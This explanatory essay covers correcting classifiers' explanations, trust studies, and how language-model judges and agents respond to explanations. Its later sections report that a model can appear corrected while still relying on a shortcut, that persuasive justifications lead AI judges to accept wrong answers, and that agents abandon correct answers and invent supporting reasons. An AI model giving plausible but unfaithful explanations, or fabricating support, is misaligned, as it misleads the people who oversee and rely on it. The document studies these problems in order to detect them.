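By this definition, people can only correct what the explanation shows them. If LIME displays three patches and the marker ranks fourth, the radiologist can't reject the marker. She also can't point to a patch that the classifier should have used.

### Correcting the marker

In the LIME example, the classifier correctly outputs "pneumonia" for a film, but the highlight is stronger on the marked corner than on the cloudy lung patch. Plain active learning would record only the label, giving the classifier one more film where the marker appears with pneumonia. With CAIPI, the radiologist confirms the label and flags the corner as irrelevant. The system then makes, say, three copies of the film with something different in the corner, labels them all "pneumonia", and retrains.

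CAIPI can fill the corner with random values, a chosen alternative, or the same corner from another training film with the same label. The last option would work badly here because a corner taken from another pneumonia film would contain a marker about 96% of the time. In the invented data for the two old hospitals, 380 of the 395 films with a cloudy lung also have a marker.

A small linear model shows why counterexamples work. Let $\phi_1$ be 1 if a lung is cloudy and $\phi_2$ be 1 if there is a marker, and let the classifier compute

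$$f = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + b$$

A positive score means pneumonia and a negative one means no pneumonia. A max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give every pneumonia film in the training set a score of at least 1 and every healthy one at most −1. Suppose it is trained on one pneumonia film with a cloudy lung and a marker, and one healthy film with neither. The smallest weights are $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, with $b = -1$. The two features get equal weight because they always appeared together. A film from the third hospital with a cloudy lung and no marker scores 0, which favors neither diagnosis.

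If we now add one counterexample, a copy of the pneumonia film without the marker, it must also score at least 1, so $w_1 + b \geq 1$. The healthy film still requires $b \leq -1$, so $w_1$ must be at least 2. With $w_1 = 2$, the marker no longer needs to contribute, so the smallest possible $w_2$ is 0. The film from the third hospital now scores 1.

Teso and Kersting give a more general version of the argument. If two copies differ only in the marker and both score exactly 1, subtracting one equation from the other gives

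$$w_2(\phi_2 - \phi_2') = 0$$

and since $\phi_2$ and $\phi_2'$ differ, $w_2$ must be 0. If one copy scores more than 1, the equation doesn't hold and some weight can remain on the marker. A neural network comes with no such guarantee, because it can treat the marker differently from film to film.

This assumes that the highlight was faithful. If the classifier never used the corner, the radiologist has spent her time correcting a flaw in the explanation method. Teso and colleagues say that asking for such a correction is deceptive to the user and uninformative for the machine. Even a faithful highlight can be hard to correct. They point out that when a highlight covers a red sports car, nobody can tell whether the model is using the car, the type of car or the colour.

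### Pictures with planted shortcuts

Teso and Kersting tested counterexamples on 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten categories. They put a grey patch in a random corner of each picture. The patch's shade revealed the category in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, a simple neural network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one counterexample per training picture, with the patch in a random shade, raised this to 82%, and adding three or five raised it to 85%.

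*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) also reports accuracy on the training pictures, which fell from 97% to 93% with one counterexample. A network that stops using a shortcut can thus look worse on data that contain the shortcut. In another experiment, a network recognised horses partly by a source tag in the corner of the photographs. Correcting this lowered its test accuracy from 78% to 73%, perhaps because the test photographs had such tags too. Someone who judged the network only by test accuracy would trust it less after the correction, even though it had become more trustworthy.

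These experiments used a simulated user who always found every irrelevant part. The researchers also corrected the entire training set, which a radiologist could never do. The results show what perfect corrections can achieve when the flaw is simple and known.

Corrections also work better with some models than with others. In another test, an image counted as positive if its four corners had the same colour, or if three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Every training image satisfied both rules or neither, so the labels alone didn't determine which rule to learn. Teso and Kersting gave corrections that supported one rule and then the other. A standard support vector machine, which tends to spread its weight over many features, hardly changed. A version that favours using few features moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections supported. When corrections have no effect,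 the problem may therefore be an unsuitable model rather than bad feedback.

### Seventeen students

To study trust, Teso and Kersting gave a questionnaire to 17 undergraduates from a deep learning course. The students learned that a tiny black-and-white image counted as positive if its two top corners were white. They then saw three sessions in which a machine supposedly learned this rule. All three sessions used the same five images, predictions (three wrong, then two right) and annotator's labels. The first session had no explanations. In the second, explanations highlighted the two top corners from the fourth image on, and in the third they never did.

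| Session | Believed it had learned to classify correctly | Believed it had learned the right rule | Wanted to check it on ten more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 65% | 35% | 82% |
| Explanations converged on the rule | 76% | 65% | 71% |
| Explanations did not converge | 29% | 12% | 41% |

The predictions were identical, so the explanations must have made the difference, though with only 17 students, the rise from 35% to 65% means from six people to eleven. The students were right to doubt a machine that highlighted the wrong corners if the highlights accurately reflected how it made its predictions, but they had no way to check that.

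But the students only watched scripted sessions in which someone else supplied labels, and no one corrected the imaginary machine's explanations. The study therefore covers watching explanations change, but not how people react when they ask for a change themselves.

Schramowski and colleagues later called this study "ad-hoc", and redesigned and reran it. Citing the newer work, Teso and colleagues observe that participants may trust AI too much from the start, which leaves explanations little room to increase trust. They conclude that there is stronger evidence that explanations help people reject bad models than that explanations help them trust good ones.

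### Correcting boxes around faces

Earlier research suggested that giving feedback would increase trust. In studies of human teams, people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their input and less if the leader ignored it. Other studies found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, therefore expected trust to rise if a system improved after feedback and to fall if it didn't.

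Their 153 participants reviewed photographs on which a simulated system had drawn boxes to mark human faces. There were 90 photographs, in three rounds of 30. One group deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. They read that the system would learn from these corrections, and waited 45 seconds after each round while it supposedly updated. The other group only said whether each result was right, and read that their answers would go to the researchers. In both groups, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. The researchers had scripted these accuracy levels, so the corrections had no effect on them.

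People who corrected boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less than those who didn't, whether it got better, stayed the same or got worse. The effect was small, with corrections accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Participants noticed changes in accuracy. Those whose system improved rated the change 1.4 standard deviations more positively than those whose system stayed the same. But the researchers found no sign that improvement affected trust.

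Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors better when they have to fix them. People spend several seconds redrawing a wrong box but move on at once from a correct one. Those who corrected boxes also differed from the others in doing more work, having to wait between rounds and having heard that the system would learn.

To separate these influences, the same researchers ran three more experiments, reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). In the first, 107 people worked with a face detector that was always 80% accurate. Some corrected its boxes while others only judged them, and half of each group believed the system was learning from their answers. This belief made no significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy.

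Honeycutt and colleagues say in their abstract that giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy in tasks of this kind. But this experiment found no significant effect of correcting boxes on trust, and they counted the effect on perceived accuracy as not significant because it was right at the usual cut-off ($p = 0.050$). The only significant difference was that people who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse. Two of the four groups also consisted of data from 2020, so this isn't an independent replication, and the finding that corrections lower trust still rests mainly on the 2020 experiment.

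### Editing lists of words

These participants were correcting boxes around faces, which are outputs rather than explanations. Some participants in the other two experiments did correct explanations. A text classifier decided whether passages came from a history or a computer science textbook, and listed the five words that had influenced it most. The researchers had deliberately corrupted it so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted as signs of history. One group gave no feedback, a second corrected the labels and rated the words, and a third also edited the list. The classifier was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds of 15 passages and, as before, never learned from the feedback.

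The second experiment had 144 online workers and the third had 94 students. In both, the kind of feedback, including edits to the explanations, had no significant effect on trust, perceived accuracy or how relevant people found the highlighted words.

People's estimates of the classifier's accuracy rose from the first round to the last in both experiments, even in the groups that gave no feedback. With the face detector, estimates had fallen. In the third experiment, the researchers varied the order of the rounds to check that the rise wasn't due to easier passages coming later.

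They propose that the difference comes from how subjective the feedback is. It is easy to see whether a box contains a face, but people can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, so participants may have gradually come to accept the classifier's choices. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments differed in many other ways, including the material, the number of cases and whether there was an explanation.

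Neither reaction is justified trust. The system's quality never changed in the 2026 experiments, so it can't have caused estimates to fall in one task and rise in the others. People whose first guess was too low may have ended up closer to the true 80%, but if they thought the classifier had improved, they were wrong. In the 2020 experiment, trust depended on whether people had drawn boxes rather than on how the system performed, though it would have made sense to rely more on a system that had just reached 90% than on one that had dropped to 70%.

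The scripted design was necessary to separate the effect of giving feedback from the effect of a better model, but it meant that none of these participants could see a real correction work. They never had the reason for more trust that comes from rejecting the marker and then finding that the classifier handles unmarked films better.

### Explanations that people can't answer

Many systems explain their outputs but offer no way to respond. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) studied how this affects people's opinion of a model. They ran two experiments with 180 people each, in which participants imagined sorting their boss's e-mail into hockey and baseball with a model's help. Some saw the three words that had most influenced each decision. Some could also correct the labels, some could name three words that the model should use, and some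 could do neither.

The first experiment used a weak model, trained on only 16 messages and 76.5% accurate. Explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, and the chance to give feedback had the opposite effects. People who got explanations without a chance to respond had the worst experience. When asked to explain their frustration ratings, 81% of the people who saw explanations said the model wasn't good enough, compared with 26% of those who saw none.

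In the second experiment, the model was 94.4% accurate, and 80% of the people with explanations called it good enough, compared with 65% of those without. Explanations therefore seem to have lowered people's opinion of the bad model and raised their opinion of the good one, as justified trust requires. However, neither explanations nor feedback had an overall effect on trust ratings for the good model. People who had to name important words without seeing the words the model used trusted it less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanations.

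Feedback raised trust with the weak model but lowered it in the 2020 face experiment, perhaps because the studies asked different questions. Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether the system performed reliably. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the model to sort their boss's e-mail, after promising those who gave feedback that the model would learn from it. A person can think a model performs poorly now and still expect the next version to be good. In fact, people who named important words for the weak model rated its accuracy lower than people who gave no feedback, much as in the face experiment.

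Their optimism had some basis. When Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback after the first experiment, the suggested words raised the model's accuracy to 86.2% on average, and the corrected labels to 83.6%. But many people who had given no feedback were optimistic too, and just over half thought the model would now correctly label a message it had got wrong before. Only 13% realised that it had no feedback to learn from. Some said that such programs learn from their mistakes, a belief that may lead people to forgive a flaw that nobody is going to fix.

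### Annotators who agree too easily

Explanations can also change the feedback people give. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) compared annotators under three conditions. Some saw only the case to label, others also saw the model's prediction, and others saw the case, the prediction and an explanation. They found that explanations helped annotators match their trust to how well the model had learned, but also added mental work and could cause anchoring, a pull towards the first answer a person sees.

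Anchoring does more damage in interactive learning than in ordinary advice, because the person's answer becomes training data. As a made-up example, suppose a classifier selects 100 difficult films for a radiologist to label, and its own labels are wrong on 40 of them. A radiologist who reads the films by herself mislabels 4 of those 40. Another, who first sees the classifier's output and a persuasive highlight, agrees with 12 of its mistakes. If both label the other 60 films correctly, the second radiologist has returned 12 wrong labels to the classifier. It will also appear to have been right on 72 films instead of 60, so her trust in it may rise because of errors she failed to correct.

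The same can happen to explanation corrections. In the experiment with the weak e-mail model, 28% of the words people chose were among the model's top three when people could see those three, compared with 21% when they couldn't. Some of that overlap may be anchoring, but people may also have noticed good words they would have missed. The words improved the model about equally in both groups, so any harm was small.

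A model's explanations are usually worst at the start, when it has seen few examples, so Teso and Kersting recommend hiding them for the first several rounds. For the same reason, a radiologist could label a film before seeing the model's output and then correct the explanation. However, Spillner and colleagues found that answering first doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice.

### Revising a language model's plan

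The evidence from large language models is thin. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot carrying balls between rooms. A conventional planning program always produced correct plans. GPT-4o, which current models far surpass, did so half the time. In one condition, people could choose one of two lines in GPT-4o's plan and have the model rewrite the plan from that line on.

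After a revision, average trust was 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for GPT-4o without revisions. But people judged only 69% of the plans correctly, compared with 76%. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the differences are real, people trusted the model more while getting worse at spotting its mistakes. Chen and colleagues warn that this could be overtrust, since the same model writes the new plan and is no better at planning than before.

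In another condition, explanations raised the share of correct judgments to 88% and hardly affected trust. This gain is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and stated in them whether the plan was correct. People in this condition read this before deciding, while people without explanations learned it only afterward.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that people reported more trust when explanations were interactive than when they were fixed. The interactive explanations let people see how a different input would change the output, but people couldn't correct the model. Neither study tested whether people trust a language model more, or with better reason, after they correct its stated reasons and it learns from the correction.

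### Approved explanations, unchanged reasons

A radiologist who has several times rejected explanations that highlight the corner of an image will probably be reassured when the highlight moves to the lung. But her corrections have trained the system to produce explanations she accepts, and it can do that while still relying on the marker in the corner for its predictions.

The risk is clearest when training acts on the explanation directly. Schramowski and colleagues adapted a method called "right for the right reasons", which adds a penalty to the usual prediction error. In simplified form,

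$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_{d} A_d\, s_d^2$$

Here $s_d$ is the slope of the output with respect to region $d$, meaning how much a tiny change there would affect the output. $A_d$ is 1 for regions the person marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike counterexamples, the penalty needs no extra training pictures. Gradient-based heatmaps show the same kind of slope, so the penalty makes them fade in the marked regions.

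A small slope doesn't prove that a region is unimportant. Let $m$ be 1 if a film has a marker and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the marker adds $2m$ to the log-odds of pneumonia. With no marker the output is 0.50, and with one it is 0.88. The slope of the log-odds is 2 everywhere, so a heatmap would show the corner. Now replace $2m$ with a steep step:

$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{-20(m - 0.5)}}$$

The outputs are still 0.50 and 0.88, but the slope of the step at both $m = 0$ and $m = 1$ is now about 0.002, roughly a thousand times smaller. The penalty nearly vanishes and the corner goes dark, yet the classifier relies on the marker as much as before.

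Counterexamples are harder to satisfy in this way because the model must give the right output when the corner is changed. But if every altered copy has random pixels in the corner, a flexible network could learn to ignore random pixels and still respond to real markers. It could also stop using the marker and rely on another sign of the hospital, such as faint scanner noise, which LIME can't highlight. The problem can arise even more simply with written rationales. If a separate language model writes them and is trained on the radiologist's approval, it can learn to mention only the lungs while the classifier stays unchanged.

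Looking at more explanations of the same kind wouldn't expose any of this. What does is changing the input and comparing outputs. Suppose four classifiers all output 0.88 for a film with a cloudy lung and a marker:

| Classifier | Highlight | Output with the marker replaced by an ordinary corner | Output for a similar lung at the third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | Corner | 0.50 | 0.50 |
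| Truly corrected | Lung | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Corrected only in appearance | Lung | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Now relies on scanner noise | Lung | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The last three classifiers have the same highlight. Replacing the marker exposes the one that was corrected only in appearance, provided the replacement differs from the ones used in training. Only films from another hospital expose the classifier that relies on scanner noise, because nobody thought of changing the noise.

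Schramowski and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a network that detected disease in sugar beet leaves. The network was 99% accurate, but heatmaps showed that it was using the agar gel under the leaf samples. After correction with the penalty, it was 95% accurate. The researchers then replaced the background with the average colour of the training images. The original network's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected network's fell to 82%. The correction had therefore changed what the network relied on, not only its heatmaps, though the remaining drop suggests it still used the background somewhat.

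The choice of replacement mattered a great deal. When the researchers used the average colour of the background alone, the uncorrected network still scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. If they had tried only this replacement, a network that depended heavily on the gel would have looked little different from one that mostly didn't.

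## What must an explanation do when an AI agent receives it?

A radiologist who marks the corner of a film as irrelevant gives a machine an explanation. The classifiers in the earlier examples could respond only by retraining, but a language model can read her reason, dispute it and change its answer. AI agents now also read explanations that other models write. For AI agents, as for people, an explanation should make reliance on a model depend on how good the model is. We can observe an agent's reliance in what it accepts and rejects, so whether it can have an attitude of trust matters little here.

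### Reasons that people give to machines

*Talking Back*, by Dix, Turchi and colleagues, describes several ways a person can give reasons. They can name the features that decided a case, or give each one a weight. A doctor might give a raised white blood cell count a weight of 0.8, a fever 0.4 and the patient's history 0.2. They can also add a concept that the data don't contain, for example by labelling some heart traces "irregular rhythm". The learner can then use it as a step between the raw trace and the diagnosis.

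People also give reasons when challenged. Some systems question a new label that conflicts with an earlier one. If a radiologist labels one film "healthy" and then a similar one "pneumonia", such a system would show her both, and she might answer that the cloudy area is much larger in the second. Dix and colleagues point out that storing her answer as two separate reasons, one for each film, would lose what the films have in common. Free text can express almost any reason, but the learner has to find the terms and rules in it. People's reasons can also be mistaken or prejudiced, so a learner shouldn't always treat them as true.

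Machines can use some explanations from people. Baskar and colleagues describe drug design experiments in which neural networks received chemists' knowledge as logical statements about molecules. The statements improved one kind of network's predictions on 71 of 73 datasets and another kind's on 63. But chemists couldn't understand the resulting networks, so explanation went only from the chemists to the networks.

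### Four replies to an explanation

Baskar and colleagues judge whether an explanation is intelligible by what its receiver does next. Under three of their six axioms, a machine's explanation is intelligible to a person if the person ratifies it, refutes it, or performs better because of it. The other three reverse the roles. The performance condition resembles Michie's ultra-strong grade of learner, except that it applies in both directions. The axioms give only sufficient conditions, so an explanation may also be intelligible to a receiver that does none of these things.

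To apply this idea to a whole exchange, Baskar and colleagues define a protocol for two agents, either of which can be a person or a machine. Each agent has five functions:

- PREDICT gives its answer for a case.
- EXPLAIN gives its reason for that answer.
- LEARN updates its model after a message.
- MATCH decides whether two predictions are the same.
- AGREE decides whether two explanations agree.

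Both agents must apply the same standards of matching and agreement during a session. One agent starts by sending a prediction and an explanation. The receiver compares these with its own and replies with one of four tags, along with its current prediction and explanation.

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions match | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
| Predictions differ | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

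In the two mixed cases, the receiver first tries to learn from the message. Let $y_s$ and $e_s$ be the sender's prediction and explanation, and let $y'$ and $e'$ be the receiver's after learning. The receiver sends REVISE if

$$\text{MATCH}(y', y_s) \wedge \text{AGREE}(e', e_s)$$

is true, meaning that it now accepts both. Otherwise it sends REFUTE.

A session is one-way intelligible for an agent if that agent sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT. It is two-way intelligible if this holds for both agents.

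### A session about one film

Suppose the flawed X-ray classifier opens a session by predicting pneumonia because of the marker in the corner. The radiologist also predicts pneumonia, but because of a cloudy patch in the left lung. Nothing in the message could persuade her that markers indicate disease, so she sends REFUTE with her own reason. The classifier learns from this and still predicts pneumonia, but now gives the lung patch as the reason, so it sends REVISE. She agrees with both the prediction and the reason and sends RATIFY. The session is two-way intelligible because the classifier has revised, she has ratified, and neither has rejected anything.

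If the classifier could not change, it and the radiologist would keep refuting each other until a limit on repeats ended the session, and the session would be intelligible for neither. If the classifier had predicted "no pneumonia" because a film had no marker, the radiologist would have disagreed with both the prediction and the reason, and sent REJECT.

A classifier that highlights the lung but still relies on the marker would have sent the same messages. The tags record the reason an agent states, which may not be the one it uses.

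This problem doesn't arise when the explanation is part of the model. Baskar and colleagues describe PEIRS, a 1993 program that interpreted pathology reports and showed the rules behind each conclusion. When a pathologist rejected a conclusion or its rules, the program added or changed a rule to fit the correction. One pathologist with no programming experience expanded the program from about 200 rules to 950 in about 120 working days. Its conclusions and reasons were both right about 92% of the time.

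### When a refutation doesn't count

Refuting an explanation is enough to show that it was intelligible under the axioms, but not under the session definition, because an agent that sends only refutations never meets that definition's condition. Baskar and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof. If the receiver refutes it and ends the session, the tag alone doesn't show whether the receiver understood the proof and found a faulty step, or couldn't follow it.

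A senior radiologist complained that a Covid explanation left out an opacification in the right upper lobe. The complaint clearly shows that the radiologist understood the explanation, but the system had no way to answer, so the session ended with a single REFUTE and counts as unintelligible. Of the 30 X-rays in that study, the radiologist ratified 17, refuted 11 and rejected 2. By the axioms, 28 explanations were intelligible, but only 17 sessions meet the definition of an intelligible session.

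Even these counts depend on some judgment. In three of the eleven refutations, the radiologist called the explanation incomplete and considered the prediction wrong. Under the protocol, disagreement with both is a rejection, so these three should have been counted as rejections.

The session definition seems too strict about replies that name a specific omission and too lenient about replies that only ratify, since naming an omission is better evidence of understanding. A simulatability test, in which the receiver predicts the model's output on new cases, would be more informative than either tag.

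### Chemists, a database and a language model

*Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024) applies the protocol with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model well behind today's. In radiology, the model diagnosed and wrote reports on 20 X-rays, four for each of five conditions. In drug synthesis, it proposed and explained ways to make 20 small molecules. Each session had at most ten messages.

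In the radiology sessions, the "human" was a fixed database of experts' diagnoses and reports. The sessions used a simple comparison to check whether two diagnoses matched and a second language model to check whether two reports agreed. In the first drug-synthesis setting, a chemist on the research team assessed the model's plans. Two chemists with different levels of training took part in the other two settings.

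| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays | Drugs, first setting | Drugs, chemist 1 | Drugs, chemist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Machine only ratified or revised, and revised at least once | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Human side only ratified or revised, and revised at least once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The radiology figures are medians of five runs, while each drug-synthesis setting had one run.

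Between 85% and 95% of sessions were two-way intelligible, but the standard was easier to meet than the original protocol's. Mestha and colleagues barred both sides from sending REJECT until a session had reached a minimum length. They also counted any change in an agent's prediction or explanation as a revision, even if it brought the two sides no closer, so a model that replaced one wrong diagnosis with another could count as having understood.

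The zeros in the last row mean different things in different columns. The radiology result was certain in advance because a database can't revise. The chemists could revise, and may have done so in some of the sessions that the row excludes because they also refuted something. Still, no chemist responded to the model only by agreeing and learning in any session. The only sessions in which the human side never refuted or rejected anything were those in which both sides ratified at once.

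The machine's revisions are also hard to interpret. In the radiology sessions, each refutation came with the expert's diagnosis and report, so the model could have reached agreement by repeating them. Mestha and colleagues guarded against this to some extent by letting the model revise only if its accuracy on a separate set of cases improved. With this check, its performance on test cases rose as sessions got longer. The sessions with the two chemists had no such check, so the model could revise without improving.

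### Agreement without truth

Two agents can ratify each other's explanations and both be wrong. For example, if an AI agent had learned the same shortcut as the flawed classifier, it would agree that the marker indicates pneumonia, and their session would count as two-way intelligible.

When an AI agent agrees with a classifier, how strongly that suggests the answer is right depends on how the agent reached it. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of films, and so is a second AI agent that makes its mistakes independently. With only two possible answers, both are right about 64% of films and both are wrong about 4%, so they agree on 68%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If the second agent instead adopts the classifier's answer whenever it reads an explanation, they agree on every film but are right about only 80%. When they agree on a film, its tag doesn't show whether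 the second agent judged the film independently or copied the classifier.

REVISE has a similar weakness. Baskar and colleagues can connect it to their axioms about performance only by assuming that an agent performs better whenever it revises to agree with the other agent, which is false for an agent that gives in to every argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a judge in court is a bad one if they never change their mind or always agree with the latest argument. To find out whether an AI agent has either fault, researchers have to give it both right and wrong explanations and measure how often it accepts each.

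### Explanations that sway AI judges

Developers often use one AI model to judge another's answers, both to evaluate models and to train them. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 such judges, all able to process images. The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, with 84 right answers and 96 wrong ones. The judges received the picture, the question and the proposed answer, sometimes with an explanation, but were never told the correct answer.

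| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 76.7% |
| An ordinary justification | 29.7% | 87.4% |
| A reasoning trace | 28.6% | 88.3% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 87.4% |

Ordinary justifications misled the judges about as much as arguments that used persuasion techniques. The judges accepted more wrong answers but also more right ones, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, from 58.3%. In signal detection terms, they needed less evidence to accept an answer, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones showed no clear change. People in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues behaved in much the same way.

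The judges responded to the content of the explanations. When Cai and colleagues attached generic text that merely resembled an explanation, the judges became slightly stricter, and reasoning about a different picture made all 14 much stricter. So the text had to support the answer to make the judges more lenient, but it didn't have to be true. Even on easy questions, 93% of which the judges could answer themselves, persuasive arguments lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

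Two of the six commercial judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. More capable models may therefore be harder to mislead, although Luna accepted more wrong answers with explanations on a second set of pictures. Instructions to judge conservatively, or to answer the question before judging, helped on average but not for every model. With the conservative instruction, one judge's rejection rate for wrong answers rose by 22.7 percentage points, while another's fell by one point.

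*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that all 14 language-model judges it tested on mathematics were susceptible to persuasive language, often giving inflated scores to incorrect solutions that contained it. If developers reward a model for explanations that such judges accept, they may train the model to give plausible explanations rather than faithful ones.

### AI teammates that give in

Agents that work together face the same problem, because each one reads what the others have written. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five agents debated multiple-choice questions. Researchers picked out 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only another agent's answer, but switched after reading the full reasoning. The reasoning was evidently persuasive in these cases, but it moved agents from right to wrong slightly more often (166 cases)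 than from wrong to right (146). In the other 175, the agent switched from one wrong answer to another.

A second experiment used one peer with a deliberately wrong answer. When the peer supported it with a plausible argument about the specific question, models adopted it in 37.2% to 87.0% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers had selected questions on which agents had seemed easy to sway, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

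Some agents also invent support for an answer after adopting it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 correctly answered "Macaronesia" when working alone. After a teammate answered "Canary Islands", it listed Macaronesia in its reasoning but chose the teammate's answer, citing a "primary archipelagic grouping" that appeared nowhere in the evidence. In another case, a model explicitly followed its teammate for the sake of consistency.

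In the protocol's terms, both agents revised. A third agent that read only the new explanation could not tell that the answer came first. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) uses a method that shows whether an agent changed its answer before it began to justify the change. Researchers make the agent answer immediately after it reads its peers' messages, before it writes any reasoning of its own. They also separate the answer in each message from the argument for it.

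*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports that explicit reasoning made agents harder to persuade but also more persuasive. An agent that argues well for a mistaken conclusion could therefore do more damage. In chains of several agents, those in the middle sometimes strengthened an argument's influence and sometimes weakened it.

### Origins, checkable claims and outcomes

If plausible text can sway AI agents, a good explanation has to give them something to check. They need, for example, provenance, a record of where each claim came from. Baskar and colleagues' protocol already stores simple provenance, such as the sender's name, with every prediction and explanation. Suppose three agents ratify a diagnosis of pneumonia, but all three are copies of one model and read the same rationale. If the provenance shows this, a fourth agent can count them as one opinion.

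Provenance also helps with security. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) notes that anyone who can influence what an agent reads may be able to steer its interpretation, for instance by hiding instructions in a document. A colleague who approves a change can also answer questions about it and face consequences, whereas an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the people who set up the system assign that responsibility. Dykstra therefore wants records to state their assumptions, the evidence, what remains unknown and who is responsible, and wants someone to keep them up to date. For the X-ray classifier, one such assumption is that every film comes from the two original hospitals, which should be dropped once a film arrives from a third.

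An agent also needs claims it can test. "The film suggests pneumonia" gives it little to check. "There is an opacity in the left lower lobe that was absent on the film of 3 March" is much better, because the agent can open the earlier film and compare. To learn what the classifier relied on, the agent would still have to replace the marker and run the classifier again, which software can do for thousands of films.

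Outcomes can show whether agreed predictions tend to be correct. The protocol includes an oracle, an infallible source of answers such as a confirmed diagnosis. Baskar and colleagues prove that if one agent knows the oracle's answer for a case and the session ends in full agreement, both agents' predictions for that case are correct. To know how far to rely on later agreements, an agent needs results from many cases. Suppose later tests confirm 190 of 200 agreed diagnoses at the two old hospitals but only 30 of 50 at the third. An agent whose reliance is justified would accept far fewer diagnoses from the third hospital without further checks, however good their explanations sound.

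The standard protocols for messages between agents don't help much with any of this. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 of them in *Beyond Message Passing* and found that most handle delivery and format well but offer little support for clarifying a request, establishing shared context or verifying meaning. An agent that receives "Book a flight to Springfield" can parse the message, but most of these protocols don't provide a standard way to ask which Springfield. Developers have to add such steps themselves, through prompts or custom code.

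### Text that helps models but tires people

A person and an AI agent often need the same evidence, but the same text may not suit both. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained small language models on questions about overlapping dates, such as where else someone worked while employed at a particular university. They compared training on four kinds of intermediate text: DeepSeek R1's long reasoning traces, summaries of those traces, explanations of them that another model wrote afterwards, and short, correct steps that a program generated. All but one of the models answered most accurately after training on R1's traces. The short, correct steps led to the lowest accuracy.

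One hundred people, 25 for each kind of text, then rated five examples on scales from 1 to 5.

| Kind of text | Helped them understand the conclusion | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| R1's traces | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Short, correct steps | 4.86 | 2.31 |

The text that helped the models most was therefore the hardest for people to follow. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should design text for training models separately from explanations for users. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), a companion paper, reports the same pattern.

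The intermediate text didn't always have to be true, either. In another experiment, Bhambri and colleagues trained models on correct answers paired with deliberately wrong steps. One small model trained this way answered 63.9% of the date questions correctly, compared with 52.9% after training on correct steps. But a larger model did slightly better with correct steps (82.0% against 79.3%), and results on two other sets of questions were mixed.

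This is only indirect evidence about AI agents as readers, because a model in training can pick up useful patterns from a text without assessing its argument, whereas an agent reading a colleague's explanation has to decide whether to accept it. The ratings also don't measure how well people could use the traces. Palod and colleagues' participants found R1's traces less helpful than one-sided arguments, but judged answers no less accurately with the traces.

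### Argument graphs

A system can serve both kinds of reader by keeping the evidence in a structured record and presenting it differently to each. In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2026) turn text that AI agents write into a graph of claims. They argue that society already relies on people without being able to inspect their brains, because we can examine their arguments, and that we should treat AI the same way.

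A language model first extracts the individual claims from a document. A smaller classifier then decides whether one claim in a pair supports the other, attacks it or does neither. The number of comparisons grows quickly (100 claims form 9,900 ordered pairs), so the system can limit them to claims in nearby sections. Finally, a solver searches for admissible sets, in which no claim attacks another and the claims together attack every outside claim that attacks one of them.

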